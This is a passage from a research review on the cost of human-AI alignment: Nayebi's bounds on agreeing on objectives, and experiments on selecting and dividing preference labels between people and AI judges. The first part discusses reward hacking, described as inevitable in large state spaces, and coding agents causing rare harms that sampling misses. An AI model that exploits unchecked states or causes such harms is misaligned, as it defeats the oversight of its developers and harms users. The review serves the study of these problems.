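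The growth with N² is less well supported than the growth with M. The proof adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, as if no message could serve two pairs at once. For 100 agents, this gives a supposed minimum of 14,850 bits per objective. But 99 of them could send their numbers to the hundredth, who adds them up and sends everyone the total. At 12 bits per message, this takes 99 × 12 × 2 = 2,376 bits per objective and leaves no two agents more than 0.025 apart. The hard case does establish growth in proportion to N, because every agent must send at least 3 bits about its own number.

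Nayebi's blog post *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025) also plays down the N² term, for a different reason. People often don't care whether AI systems agree with each other as long as they agree with us, so the cost that matters grows with N rather than N². It therefore treats the number of objectives as the more fundamental bottleneck.

### States, and an upper bound

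The number of states enters when Nayebi restricts how agents communicate. Suppose each bit can change the relative likelihood of two states by at most a fixed factor, and the agents first settle on a common prior by a standard method. For suitably arranged private knowledge, the lower bound becomes

Ω(M N² [Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits

With a factor of 2 and ν = 0.2, the proof implies that one pair needs about 29 bits to reach a common prior over 101 states, and about 290 bits over 1,001 states. A milder restriction requires only that the agents' beliefs end closer than they began, and it replaces Dν with ν. Since ν is at most 1 in that result, this adds little extra communication.

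Agreement is always possible in the model. Nayebi's method deals with one objective at a time. The agents pass their expectations around until their beliefs are compatible with a common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue until they agree, after at most

O(M N² D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages

where O means "at most, up to a constant factor". The same bound holds if the agents report only whether their expectation is high, medium or low.

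| Doubled quantity | Lower bound, any method | Lower bound, restricted messages | Upper bound, first term | Upper bound, second term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives (M) | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 8 |
| Agents (N) | × 4 | × 4 | × 4 | × 128 |
| States (D) | no change | up to × 2 | × 2 | no change |

For the five objectives and four agents in the example, the second term of the upper bound is about 82 billion messages, ignoring the constant. The bound guarantees that the conversation ends, but it is a poor estimate of how long the conversation would last.

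### Noise and limited computing power

These bounds assume that agents can calculate anything instantly. In a more realistic version, an agent can only score a given state and draw random states from another agent's prior. Nayebi counts the time for people and AI systems separately, because asking a person usually takes longer.

Before the conversation starts, each agent prepares a tree of random samples, with one level per message and B branches at each point. As messages arrive, the agent follows the matching branches and uses them to estimate its expected score. A conversation of R messages therefore needs about B^R samples.

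Messages in this version are also noisy, because the sender rounds its expected score and adds a small random offset, most often zero. The width of the noise, α, must be between ε/50 and ε/40, and B must be at least 1/α. With ε = 0.025, B is at least 1,600, so three messages require about 4 billion samples and ten require about 10³². The guaranteed time grows exponentially with the number of states. The number of objectives only multiplied the earlier lower bounds, but here it also appears in an exponent.

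The paper illustrates this with two agents who share a prior and have one objective and very loose tolerances (ε = δ = 1/2). If they must also be hard to tell apart from ideal reasoners, the formula gives a number of computations with more than ten trillion digits. This is only an upper bound for this method, and a better method might need far fewer computations.

### Failures too rare to sample

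A lower bound also applies to agents that learn by sampling. If two agents' priors differ by only ν, they may need on the order of 1/ν samples to detect the difference. Suppose a coding agent does something harmful on one request in a million. A random sample of 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including a failure, and raising that chance to 95% requires about three million requests.

Nayebi then lets the difference shrink as e^−D, and this choice makes the number of samples grow as e^D. If all D states were equally likely, finding a particular one would take on the order of D samples. That could still be far too many, because D is often astronomically large, so the practical conclusion doesn't depend on exponential growth.

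Such failures barely affect the agreement criterion. A harmful act on one request in a million changes an average score by at most one millionth, so a person and a model can agree within ε while disagreeing completely about that act. To make the criterion sensitive to rare harms, the objective has to give them extra weight, for example by averaging over only the worst outcomes. Nayebi's post notes that the framework can accommodate extreme events this way.

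The paper concludes from these results that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" when the state space is large. This also assumes that the system will end up in the states nobody sampled and exploit them. That is a reasonable worry, given how readily training exploits mistakes in a reward model. But the proofs don't rule out that a system could generalize correctly from the states people did check.

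### Fewer objectives and chosen states

Nayebi's first recommendation is to agree on less. The paper suggests compressing the objectives, delegating some of them, or disclosing preferences gradually instead of specifying everything at the start. For a coding agent, the blog post suggests asking only for complete, well-documented, working code and tests. For general use, it proposes corrigibility, meaning that a system accepts correction and shutdown. Nayebi expresses this as five objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, preserving the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and, last, the task itself.

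The second recommendation is to supervise some states much more closely than others. Developers would look for failures where mistakes do the most harm, use adversarial tests with several rounds of interaction, and set a separate ε and δ for each group of states. Nayebi repeated both recommendations in a talk in June 2026.

Suppose all the coding agent's failures occur among the 0.1% of requests that involve deleting files, and that one in a thousand of those requests fails. About 3,000 random samples from that group then give a 95% chance of finding a failure, compared with three million samples from all requests. But if the failures occur outside the group, those 3,000 samples will never reveal them, which is a good reason to keep some random checks there too.

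*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), a lecture for students, also suggests reducing the number of states directly by passing a system's tasks through a classifier that developers can steer.

### What a short list leaves out

The number of objectives depends partly on how people count them. Averaging the five chatbot objectives into one would reduce the example from 90 bits to 18, because the agents would no longer have to agree on each objective. Two agents who agree about the average to within 0.025 might be 0.125 apart on privacy and agree exactly on the other four. In the post, Nayebi advises against this kind of compression, because a system with a single unrestricted reward may trade safety for performance.

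Leaving out an objective causes a similar problem. A coding agent could produce complete, documented, working code that writes users' passwords to a log file. Even precise agreement on the listed objectives doesn't ensure privacy if privacy isn't one of them.

*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* argues that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, remain practical to train, and withstand attacks and changed conditions. If that is right, a short list of objectives makes training more practical partly by representing fewer people's values.

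Somebody also has to choose the list. In the lecture, Nayebi argues that writing down all of human ethics won't work, because values vary too much with context and culture for a consensus. The proposed alternative is to choose a few values for each setting, or a few that nearly everyone accepts. An extended version of the paper leaves the tolerances ε and δ to public policy. This doesn't settle who decides when people disagree about the list itself, and the bounds take M as given, so they leave out the cost of that negotiation. A list of values that nearly everyone accepts will also tend to omit whatever matters mainly to a minority. (Whose preferences developers sample is a related choice.)

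Corrigibility avoids some of these disputes, but it uses a lot of human attention. Its first objective is to wait for approval, so someone has to judge the proposed actions.

A commenter on the post also objected to the strict order of priority, arguing that a system maximizing expected value this way would in practice attend only to the first objective, because it could almost never be certain that it had done everything possible for that objective. Nayebi replied that the four safety objectives check only the next action, and that waiting for approval fully satisfies the first. The commenter accepted the mathematics but thought it would be hard to build an AI system that really looks no further than the next action on those objectives.

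### What a pretrained model already knows

Nayebi calls the model a best case, because its agents are rational and cooperative, and argues that real alignment can only be harder. But the lower bounds describe the worst-case problem for those agents, in which each agent's number is random and nobody can guess it. A language model trained on a huge amount of human writing can often predict much of what a person wants. If it could already predict the person's number to within an eighth of the range, the minimum needed from that person would fall from 3 bits to zero.

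The proof of the bound that grows with D also depends on an extreme case. With 101 states and ν set to 0.2, one agent is 99% sure that the true state is among the first 23, and the other is 99% sure that it is among the last 23. Their priors can be almost as far apart as possible because 0.2 is only the minimum distance between them. This seems a poor description of a person and a model that has learned from millions of people's writing.

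In an online discussion, a reader put a version of this objection to Nayebi, arguing that if a model could work out nearly all human values from its pretraining data, people would only have to point it to those values. Nayebi answered that the model must still resolve the same ambiguity during pretraining, so the bound applies wherever the bits come from. The reader agreed, but pointed out that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others.

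The reader's point matters more for a feedback budget, which only has to cover what people must still supply after pretraining. Nayebi's extended version allows for this too, concluding that simply collecting more human feedback can't keep pace unless the original training has already narrowed the range of tasks and states, for instance by giving the model prior beliefs that favour human objectives. How far current pretraining does this is an empirical question that can't be settled from the bounds.

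## Simulations and training experiments on choosing which comparisons to label

Nayebi recommends concentrating supervision on the cases that matter most, but a developer with thousands of unlabelled pairs of answers still needs a rule for picking the next pair to show someone. Active selection is a family of such rules that use what a model has learned so far to pick the pairs whose labels should teach it the most. In some computer experiments, active selection matched or beat random choice with at most a sixth of the labels. In others it made no difference or did worse. Nearly all of these experiments used simulated judges, AI judges or stored labels, so they provide little evidence about how people cope with the pairs an algorithm picks.

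### Score, label, update, repeat

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, set out the usual procedure. It starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs, which can be large even when there are few items: 100 robot clips form 4,950 pairs. The developer also needs a reward model that gives some indication of how uncertain its predictions are. One way to get this is to train an ensemble, meaning several reward models with different random starting points, and see where their predictions differ. The algorithm then

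1. gives every pair in the pool a score for how useful its label would be,
2. asks a person to label the pair with the highest score,
3. updates the reward model with the new label, and
4. returns to step 1 until the feedback budget runs out.

Random choice replaces the first two steps with a lottery and leaves the rest alone, which makes it the natural baseline.

Labelers can't wait for a model to retrain after every pair they label, so developers usually collect labels in batches. But the 50 pairs with the highest scores may be near copies of each other, in which case 50 labels provide little more information than one.

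Scoring also takes computing power. With an ensemble, every model retrains on all the labels collected so far. Zhou and Biyik's method instead keeps a compact description of the reward model's uncertainty and updates it with each new label. On simulated control tasks, it learned at least as much per label as four other ways of tracking uncertainty and ran much faster. The policies trained on its reward models performed about as well as the other methods' policies, so a reward model that learns from fewer labels doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy.

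### What makes a label informative

The simplest score is outcome uncertainty, which is highest when the reward model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. Selecting pairs by this score alone can waste the whole labelling budget. If a hundred labels have already shown that two answers are equally good, the next label for that pair still has 1 bit of entropy but adds almost no information about which answer is better. A rule based only on outcome uncertainty will keep selecting that pair.

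Now take a pair where two reward models fit the earlier labels equally well. One gives answer A a 90% chance of winning and the other gives it 10%. The average is again 50% and the entropy is again 1 bit, but this time the label helps to show which model is right. Expected information gain measures how much:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for this pair and 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the pair known to be equal. With a real reward model there are far more than two possibilities, so the algorithm averages over a sample of plausible models.

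Disagreement within an ensemble is a cheaper substitute, and the one Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. It is usually the variance of the models' predictions. These illustrative cases show how the three scores compare when there are two equally plausible models:

| Chance that A wins, according to each model | Outcome uncertainty (bits) | Disagreement (variance) | Expected information gain (bits) |
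|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 40% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 90% and 10% | 1 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| 21% and 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 90% and 90% | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring comparisons by disagreement avoids the problem with equal pairs, but it gives the 60/40 and 21/1 cases the same score, even though a label is worth about three times as much in the 21/1 case.

D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, chooses comparisons by how much information their labels provide together. Many reward models represent each answer as a long list of numbers, called features, and score it with a weighted sum of them. A comparison provides information about the weights of the features on which the two answers differ. Liu and colleagues represent this information as a matrix in which each entry is the product of two feature differences and p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance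 that answer A wins. D-optimal design picks the pair that most increases the determinant of the sum of these matrices. Roughly, the larger the determinant, the smaller the range of weights that still fit the labels.

Suppose there are only two features, length and politeness, and every comparison is about one of them. After ten comparisons on length and one on politeness, the determinant is proportional to 10 × 1 = 10. Another comparison on length would raise it to 11, while another on politeness would raise it to 20, so the rule picks politeness. For the same reason, the rule discourages near copies in a batch.

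Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design uses labels to reduce uncertainty even when it is already clear which answer is better. If the difference between answers A and B lies somewhere between 1 and 5, A is better despite the wide range. If it lies between −0.5 and 1, the range is narrower but the better answer is still unknown. Their rule takes the margin of uncertainty around each estimated difference and subtracts the size of the estimate. The first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the rule selects the second pair for a person to label.

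Zhao and Jun also prove that their rule can need far fewer labels in a case built to show the difference. The case has 100 unrelated comparisons, of which 99 have a true difference of 1 and one has a difference of 0.1. A rule that always picks the pair with the widest uncertainty spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of 10,000. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labelling the 99 clear cases early and needs on the order of 200, leaving out constants and logarithms.

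One of the simulations had 60 easy pairs and 40 close ones, and the close pairs all differed along one shared direction. The outcome-uncertainty rule used its labels on the close pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. After 20,000 labels, it had settled fewer pairs with confidence than any other method, including random choice.

Results on real preferences were less dramatic. Zhao and Jun hid the labels in a public dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, then revealed them 50 at a time for the comparisons each rule selected. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while outcome uncertainty started slowly and caught up. The combined rule gave the highest accuracy throughout. However, they trained only the last layer of a reward model, on top of a small, fixed language model.

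### Choosing the person as well as the pair

Annotators also differ in reliability. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability number, β, which multiplies the difference between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. The algorithm can then score every combination of pair and annotator.

The best rater to ask depends on how close the two answers' scores are. In an illustrative case, an ordinary rater has a β of 1, an expert has a β of 3, and each answer is equally likely beforehand to be the better one. If the scores differ by 5, the ordinary rater's label carries 0.94 bits of information and the expert's carries almost 1. If they differ by 0.2, the ordinary rater's label carries about 0.007 bits and the expert's about 0.06, nearly nine times as much. An expert who charges four times as much is therefore worth paying for only on the close pair.

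A single reliability parameter β per person is often too crude, since a doctor may be reliable on drug doses but not on Python. Liu and colleagues describe a method that lets reliability vary with the type of conversation and uses D-optimal design to choose the pair and the annotator together. They present the theory but report no experiments measuring how much it saves.

The formula for choosing annotators assumes that everyone ranks answers in the same order and that people differ only in how much noise they add. Someone with unusual values will therefore look like a careless rater, and an algorithm that selects for reliable labels will send that person fewer and fewer comparisons. A developer who wants to represent a varied population would need to set quotas or model the groups separately. Deciding whether a person or an AI should label a case is a similar problem, but the difference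 in price is much larger.

### A tournament among 100 simulated items

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report one of the largest savings. They gave each of 100 items a hidden true value, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. A formula, rather than people, decided each comparison at random, with the higher-valued item more likely to win and ties more common between close items. They then estimated the 100 values and measured success by the correlation between the estimated and true values.

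Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. Every item starts with the same rating, so the first round is random. After each round, the algorithm updates the ratings and prioritizes the pairs with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that one item beats the other. This measures how uncertain the outcome is. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say it approximates information gain, but it would be highest for two items already known to be equal, even though comparing them again would add little information.

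The simulations compared methods on budgets from 500 to 20,000 comparisons, and each was repeated 100 times. Swiss InfoGain used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model trained on random pairs needed more than 17,500 to beat it, which is more than three times the number of possible pairs. The reported saving is about 86%.

In a separate test with a fixed budget, the paper reports that every method except a full round robin used around 550 comparisons, and that Swiss InfoGain beat even the round robin, which used 4,950. The number of comparisons remains unclear because the paper doesn't explain why the same method used about 550 in this test and up to 2,500 in the other.

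It is also hard to attribute a sevenfold saving to the pairing rule. In a Bradley–Terry model, the information that a label gives about the difference between two items is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other. This peaks at 0.25 when the items are evenly matched. Two random items in this simulation are about 226 points apart on average. Leaving ties aside, the value for such a pair is 0.23 under the formula printed in the paper, or 0.17 under the standard chess formula, which better fits the percentages in the text. Even under the chess formula, choosing perfectly even pairs could therefore increase the information per label by only about half.

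A weak baseline may explain part of the rest. In the published pseudocode, the Bradley–Terry model trains for only 20 small steps, which may be too few when labels are scarce. The simulated judges may also have been less noisy than the text implies. When every answer is correct, a method that adapts its questions to earlier answers can sort a list with far fewer comparisons than random pairing.

Swiss InfoGain also has to wait for each round's results, while a team can prepare random pairs before the raters arrive.

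### Random choice in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection for training a language model on comparisons of its own answers, the setting where developers would most want it to work. The experiments used an online form of DPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, an AI judge labels some pairs of them, training adjusts the model, and the updated model writes the next set. They covered four open models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained for harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5.

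The active rule first kept the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then picked the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward. Implicit reward measures how much more likely the model has become to write an answer since DPO training began. Random selection used the same number of labels.

Active selection brought no consistent gain over random choice. The main measure was how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO, so 50% means no improvement. With GPT-5 as the judge, random choice reached 54.7% and active selection 49.0%. Random choice had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Active selection also took 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, against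 9 seconds for random choice.

Active selection did seem to help one fragile model. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, random choice sometimes made the model lose much of its general ability. In one run judged by a safety reward model, its answers got shorter and shorter until it returned nothing for any of 16 test prompts. The judge still preferred this model more than 70% of the time. With this judge, average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points under random choice but barely changed under active selection. Results were similar with the weak reward model as the judge.

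This protection wasn't dependable. On general instructions, active selection led to collapses, including with one combination of model and judge where random choice caused none. Most of these averages come from only three or a few more runs, so a single collapse can change the result.

Oh and colleagues call their rule uncertainty-based, but its second stage picks the pairs whose winner the model can already predict most confidently. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about expected information gain. They acknowledge that they tested only one active method and no very large models.

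### Experiments that did find gains

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) also trained language models with DPO and AI labels but reached a much more favourable conclusion. For each prompt, they collected answers from 30 open models of very different sizes. A reward model estimated each answer's quality and its own uncertainty, and a selection rule picked one pair for the judge.

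The paper's two new rules select pairs in which one answer is probably much better than the other. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones. With the full set of prompts, the new rules raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.120 and 0.127, compared with 0.046 for random choice. A rule that picked the most uncertain pairs raised it by only 0.016, so active selection could be clearly better or clearly worse than random choice, depending on the rule.

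DPO learns from the text of both answers as well as the label, because it makes the model more likely to write the better answer and less likely to write the worse one. A pair with a wide gap in quality can therefore be useful for training even when anyone could predict its label, which then teaches almost nothing about preferences. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a wide gap gives a clearer training signal than two strong answers that a judge can barely separate.

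Another of their results supports this reading. The highest average gain after DPO, 0.137, came from an older method that uses no judge. It pairs an answer from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and treats the large model's answer as the better one. On these benchmarks, then, much of the benefit came from pairing a good answer with a bad one, and less came from learning which answer the judge preferred.

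The results were different for reward models. The method without a judge did far worse than random choice, which performed well. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this strong performance to the variety of the randomly chosen pairs. Their own rules still performed best, but the saving in labels was smaller. A reward model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match one trained on the complete original dataset.

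Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, found gains from the opposite rule. In each of four existing datasets, they used an already trained model to calculate the implicit reward of both answers in every pair, and kept the 10% of pairs in which the preferred answer's reward exceeded the other's by the least. DPO on these difficult pairs beat DPO on a random 10% for all four datasets, and often beat DPO on the full dataset. On the largest dataset, which contains 385,000 human preferences, reward models reached 70.6% accuracy when trained on the difficult pairs, 68.8% on random pairs and 70.1% on all pairs.

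These results don't necessarily contradict those of Melikidze and colleagues, because the pools were different. In at least one of Qi and colleagues' datasets, each pair consisted of the best and worst of several answers, so even a difficult pair probably had a real difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues drew answers from 30 models, so a small gap could easily mean that two excellent answers were equally good.

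Qi and colleagues' method doesn't save any labelling, though. Calculating the gap requires knowing which answer people preferred, so people must label every comparison before the method can make training more efficient. It also relies on a selector model trained on many earlier preferences.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tested selection with new labels on a very small language model of 70 million parameters. Its rule picks a promising answer and then a rival, chosen for its strength, for how hard the result is to predict, or for a mixture of both. Another AI model supplied the labels in place of a human annotator. After 1,400 comparisons, the best version of the rule produced a reward model with 59.7% accuracy, against 56.1% for random choice, averaged over three runs. After 3,500, the figures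 were 63.5% and 54.9%, but from a single run. Random choice scored slightly lower with more than twice the labels, which suggests that the single-run figures are quite noisy.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because two different tasks share a name. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos had 100 fixed values to estimate, and each comparison gave direct information about two of them. A reward model has to score answers that nobody has labelled, so it needs examples of many kinds, and random selection provides that variety with almost no effort. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos claim only to build a better set of comparisons and don't propose to replace the reward model. Their result is more relevant to ranking a few dozen chatbots or a shortlist of policies than to training a model on open-ended conversation.

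Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection adds little after pretraining because a model that already knows a great deal needs only a small adjustment, which almost any sample of its answers can provide. The gains on Cercola and colleagues' tiny model fit this explanation. But strong pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues still found big differences between selection rules when they started from a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, larger than any that Oh and colleagues used.

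The source of the answers may matter more. Both teams favoured pairs with a large predicted gap. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, whereas Oh and colleagues had only different attempts by one model, which are likely to be closer in quality. If so, no rule could have found the wide gaps that mattered in the other experiment. Running the same rule on both kinds of pool would test this.

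Whether active selection is worth its cost depends on how expensive labels are compared with computing. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour for a processor, the extra 172 seconds per cycle in Oh and colleagues' experiment cost about 14 cents, which is hard to justify when an AI judge supplies labels for a fraction of a cent. An expert who earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes per comparison costs about $17 per label, so avoiding one such label would pay for the extra computing in more than a hundred cycles. These savings require a selection rule that reduces the number of labels needed, and the rule in Oh and colleagues' experiment did not.

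Every estimate of information gain assumes some level of noise in the rater's answers, and for expensive human labels this assumption is the most doubtful part of the calculation. The selection rule may pick exactly the pairs on which it fails. Experiments with simulated or AI judges can't show how often this happens with people, and neither can experiments that reuse human labels collected before the algorithm chose any pairs.

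## Training experiments on dividing labels between people and AI

An AI judge can label a comparison for a small fraction of what a person costs, so a team with a fixed feedback budget must decide which labels are worth a person's time. In training experiments, splitting the money between human and AI data by a fixed ratio brought no benefit, while sending selected cases to people worked well with far fewer human labels. The size of that saving is uncertain because several of the experiments reused old answers instead of collecting new human labels, and in the most striking one a model had first reversed up to a quarter of those answers.

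### What a label costs

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human preference label costs about $1.30. They took the $60,000 or more that Ganguli and colleagues paid crowdworkers for a 2022 project on provoking harmful answers, and divided it by the number of examples. The result is a guess at what similar data would cost today and covers only the raters' pay.

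For each synthetic example, one AI model wrote the text and two candidate answers, and another model chose between the answers. Each example cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summarization. On the helpfulness task, $1,000 could buy 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. Judging accounted for nearly all of the synthetic cost because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. With one vote per pair, a synthetic example would have cost about 0.05 cents.

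The price of human labels varies much more. Christiano and colleagues estimate that their comparisons of short clips would cost about 0.7 cents each, less than Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic examples. Expert labels are at the expensive end. The blogger ddkang estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that good human data for the later stages of training costs more than the computing does.

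### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO. They tested budgets between $100 and $1,000 for both human and AI data, and a $13,000 budget for human data only, enough for 10,000 examples. All the human examples came from existing public datasets. An AI judge compared each model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that the model won.

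On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data made most of their gains from the first few hundred dollars of data, then levelled off or got worse. Olmo-3-7B's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when its budget reached $1,000. Models trained on HelpSteer3, the best of the human datasets, barely improved with budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

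On summarization, human data didn't catch up for any model. Qwen-2.5-7B got worse at first, as its win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human examples. The win rate took about 6,000 examples to recover and reached only 53% with 12,000 examples (worth $15,600).

Preference data from people can also be poor. Models trained on a dataset inferred from Reddit votes performed worse than the untrained models in all three model families. Banerjee and colleagues point out that Reddit votes reward humour and visibility as well as helpfulness.

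These experiments compare whole datasets, so they are weaker evidence about who should give the labels. A fairly recent model wrote the synthetic answers, while the human summarization data dates from 2020. Because training began by imitating the preferred answers, a model could benefit from better-written answers regardless of who chose them.

The scoring may also favour synthetic data. One AI judge labelled the synthetic examples and a different one scored the trained models, and the two may share biases. Two of the researchers checked the scoring judge on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. These results make a gross failure unlikely, but 50 comparisons are too few to rule out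 a modest shared bias. The judge's instructions for summaries also made brevity and format nearly decisive, and models trained on human summaries wrote more than twice as much on average as models trained on synthetic ones.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried splitting $13,000 between human and synthetic data, with 95% to 99% going to human data. At 95%, the remaining $650 bought about 64,000 synthetic helpfulness examples, alongside 9,500 human ones. In nearly every case the mixture did worse on average than the better of the two pure sources. For Llama-3.1-8B on summaries, the mixtures scored 52% to 56%, against 59% for the best human data and 72% for the best synthetic data. They conclude that practitioners should probably use only one source.

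### Sending the doubtful labels to people

Routing means deciding case by case whether a person or an AI gives the label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a method that looks for the AI's likely mistakes and has people check some of them. It works as follows:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those labels.
3. For each comparison, the algorithm takes the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o preferred and subtracts its score for the other answer. It then ranks the comparisons by this difference.
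4. At the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model contradicts the label most strongly, the algorithm reverses the label without asking anyone.
5. People label a batch of comparisons from the next region up, where the reward model is doubtful or mildly disagrees.
6. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that look most reliable. The process then returns to step 3.

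A reward model mostly learns patterns that hold across many labels, so a label that breaks those patterns is suspect. The algorithm looks for sharp bends in the ranked scores to decide where each region begins. For example, if the region of strong agreement ends at a difference of +3, the algorithm reverses the labels below −3.

Xu and colleagues tested this method on a random quarter of each of two datasets, with people labelling 4% of that quarter per round. The final reward model then labelled all the data. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o alone agreed with the reference labels 74.7% of the time. After people labelled 6% of the full dataset, the reward model agreed with 89.6% of the reference labels on new comparisons. On a dataset of summaries, GPT-4o alone reached 78.8% agreement, and the reward model reached 88.0% after people labelled 7% of the full dataset.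 At $1.30 a label, labelling 6% of the first dataset would cost about $12,600, and labelling all of it would cost about $209,000.

They also trained a small language model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another AI judge, compared its answers with those of the same model before DPO:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, helpfulness and harmlessness | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
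| GPT-4o plus randomly placed human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after a model reversed some labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The last two rows point to a serious weakness in the experiment. Xu and colleagues collected no new human labels. They simulated human answers with the labels already in the datasets, but first they trained a reward model on those labels and reversed every label that didn't match the model's prediction. This changed 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in the other, and all the experiments used the altered labels as the correct answers.

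Xu and colleagues argue that many of the original labels were mistakes, and the higher win rates after the reversal support this. But some of the reversed labels were probably honest judgements that a reward model couldn't predict. Removing them makes the remaining labels easier for the next reward model to learn. Real raters would probably have to label more than 6% or 7% to get the same result.

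Accuracy rose by about 15 points, although people labelled only 6% of the comparisons. Each human label can correct at most one error, so those labels could directly raise accuracy by at most 6 points. Most of the gain must have come from reward models applying what they had learned to comparisons nobody had checked, which is the step that the altered labels made easier.

Choosing the right cases also wasn't enough without repeating the human labels and filtering out doubtful AI ones. In a test with the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds of the full method reached 87.7% on the first dataset. Without those two steps, it reached 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels at all (75.7%), because the few human labels had almost no effect among so many AI ones. The random baseline in the table also seems to have lacked both steps, so its low score doesn't show how much the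 choice of cases contributed.

The ranking also doesn't help people find errors that the AI makes consistently. If GPT-4o always favoured longer answers, the reward model would learn to favour them too, and the affected comparisons would rise to the top of the ranking. Xu and colleagues ask people to check less than 0.1% of the data there. That would be enough to catch a gross misunderstanding of the task, but probably not a bias that decides one comparison in fifty.

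### Predicting the best mix

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, chose the cases for people in a different way. Their method, HyPER, predicts how good a reward model would be under each possible division of the labels. They first collected new labels from crowdworkers for about 10,000 comparisons and had GPT-4 label the same ones. The rest of the procedure has four steps:

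1. Build many versions of the dataset, each taking some labels from people and the rest from GPT-4.
2. Train a reward model on each version and record its score on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons.
3. Fit a statistical model that predicts this score from the kinds of comparison that went to people, for example how many had long prompts or two very similar answers.
4. Use it to predict the scores of new mixes without training on them, and pick the mix with the highest prediction.

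The best mixes beat both all-human and all-AI labels by 7% to 13% on RewardBench. The advantage was 2% to 3% when reward models picked the best of several answers on other benchmarks. Miranda (2024) adds in *Hybrid preferences*, a post for the Allen Institute for AI, that people needed to label only about 37% of the new dataset for the mix to beat the fully human-labelled version.

People helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity, measured by the number of goals and constraints in the request. Miranda suggests that simple cases may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI. If so, a rule that sends people whatever the AI finds hardest would often send them cases they can't judge well. RLTHF is vulnerable to this problem, and its experiments couldn't have detected it because the simulated human answers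 were correct by definition.

Before HyPER can save any human labelling, its predictor needs a large set of comparisons labelled by both people and an AI. Miranda and colleagues found that the predictor also worked on other datasets, so a team might not have to collect such a set every time. A bigger concern is that HyPER picks mixes of human and AI labels by their predicted RewardBench score, and Miranda and colleagues then report its success on the same benchmark. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) examined 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that increases in RewardBench scores from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently come with higher scores on seven newer benchmarks. The smaller gain of 2% to 3% may therefore better indicate how much HyPER helps.

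### Curating 40 million comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI used people to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million existing comparisons, many already labelled by AI models, and tried to work out which labels to trust.

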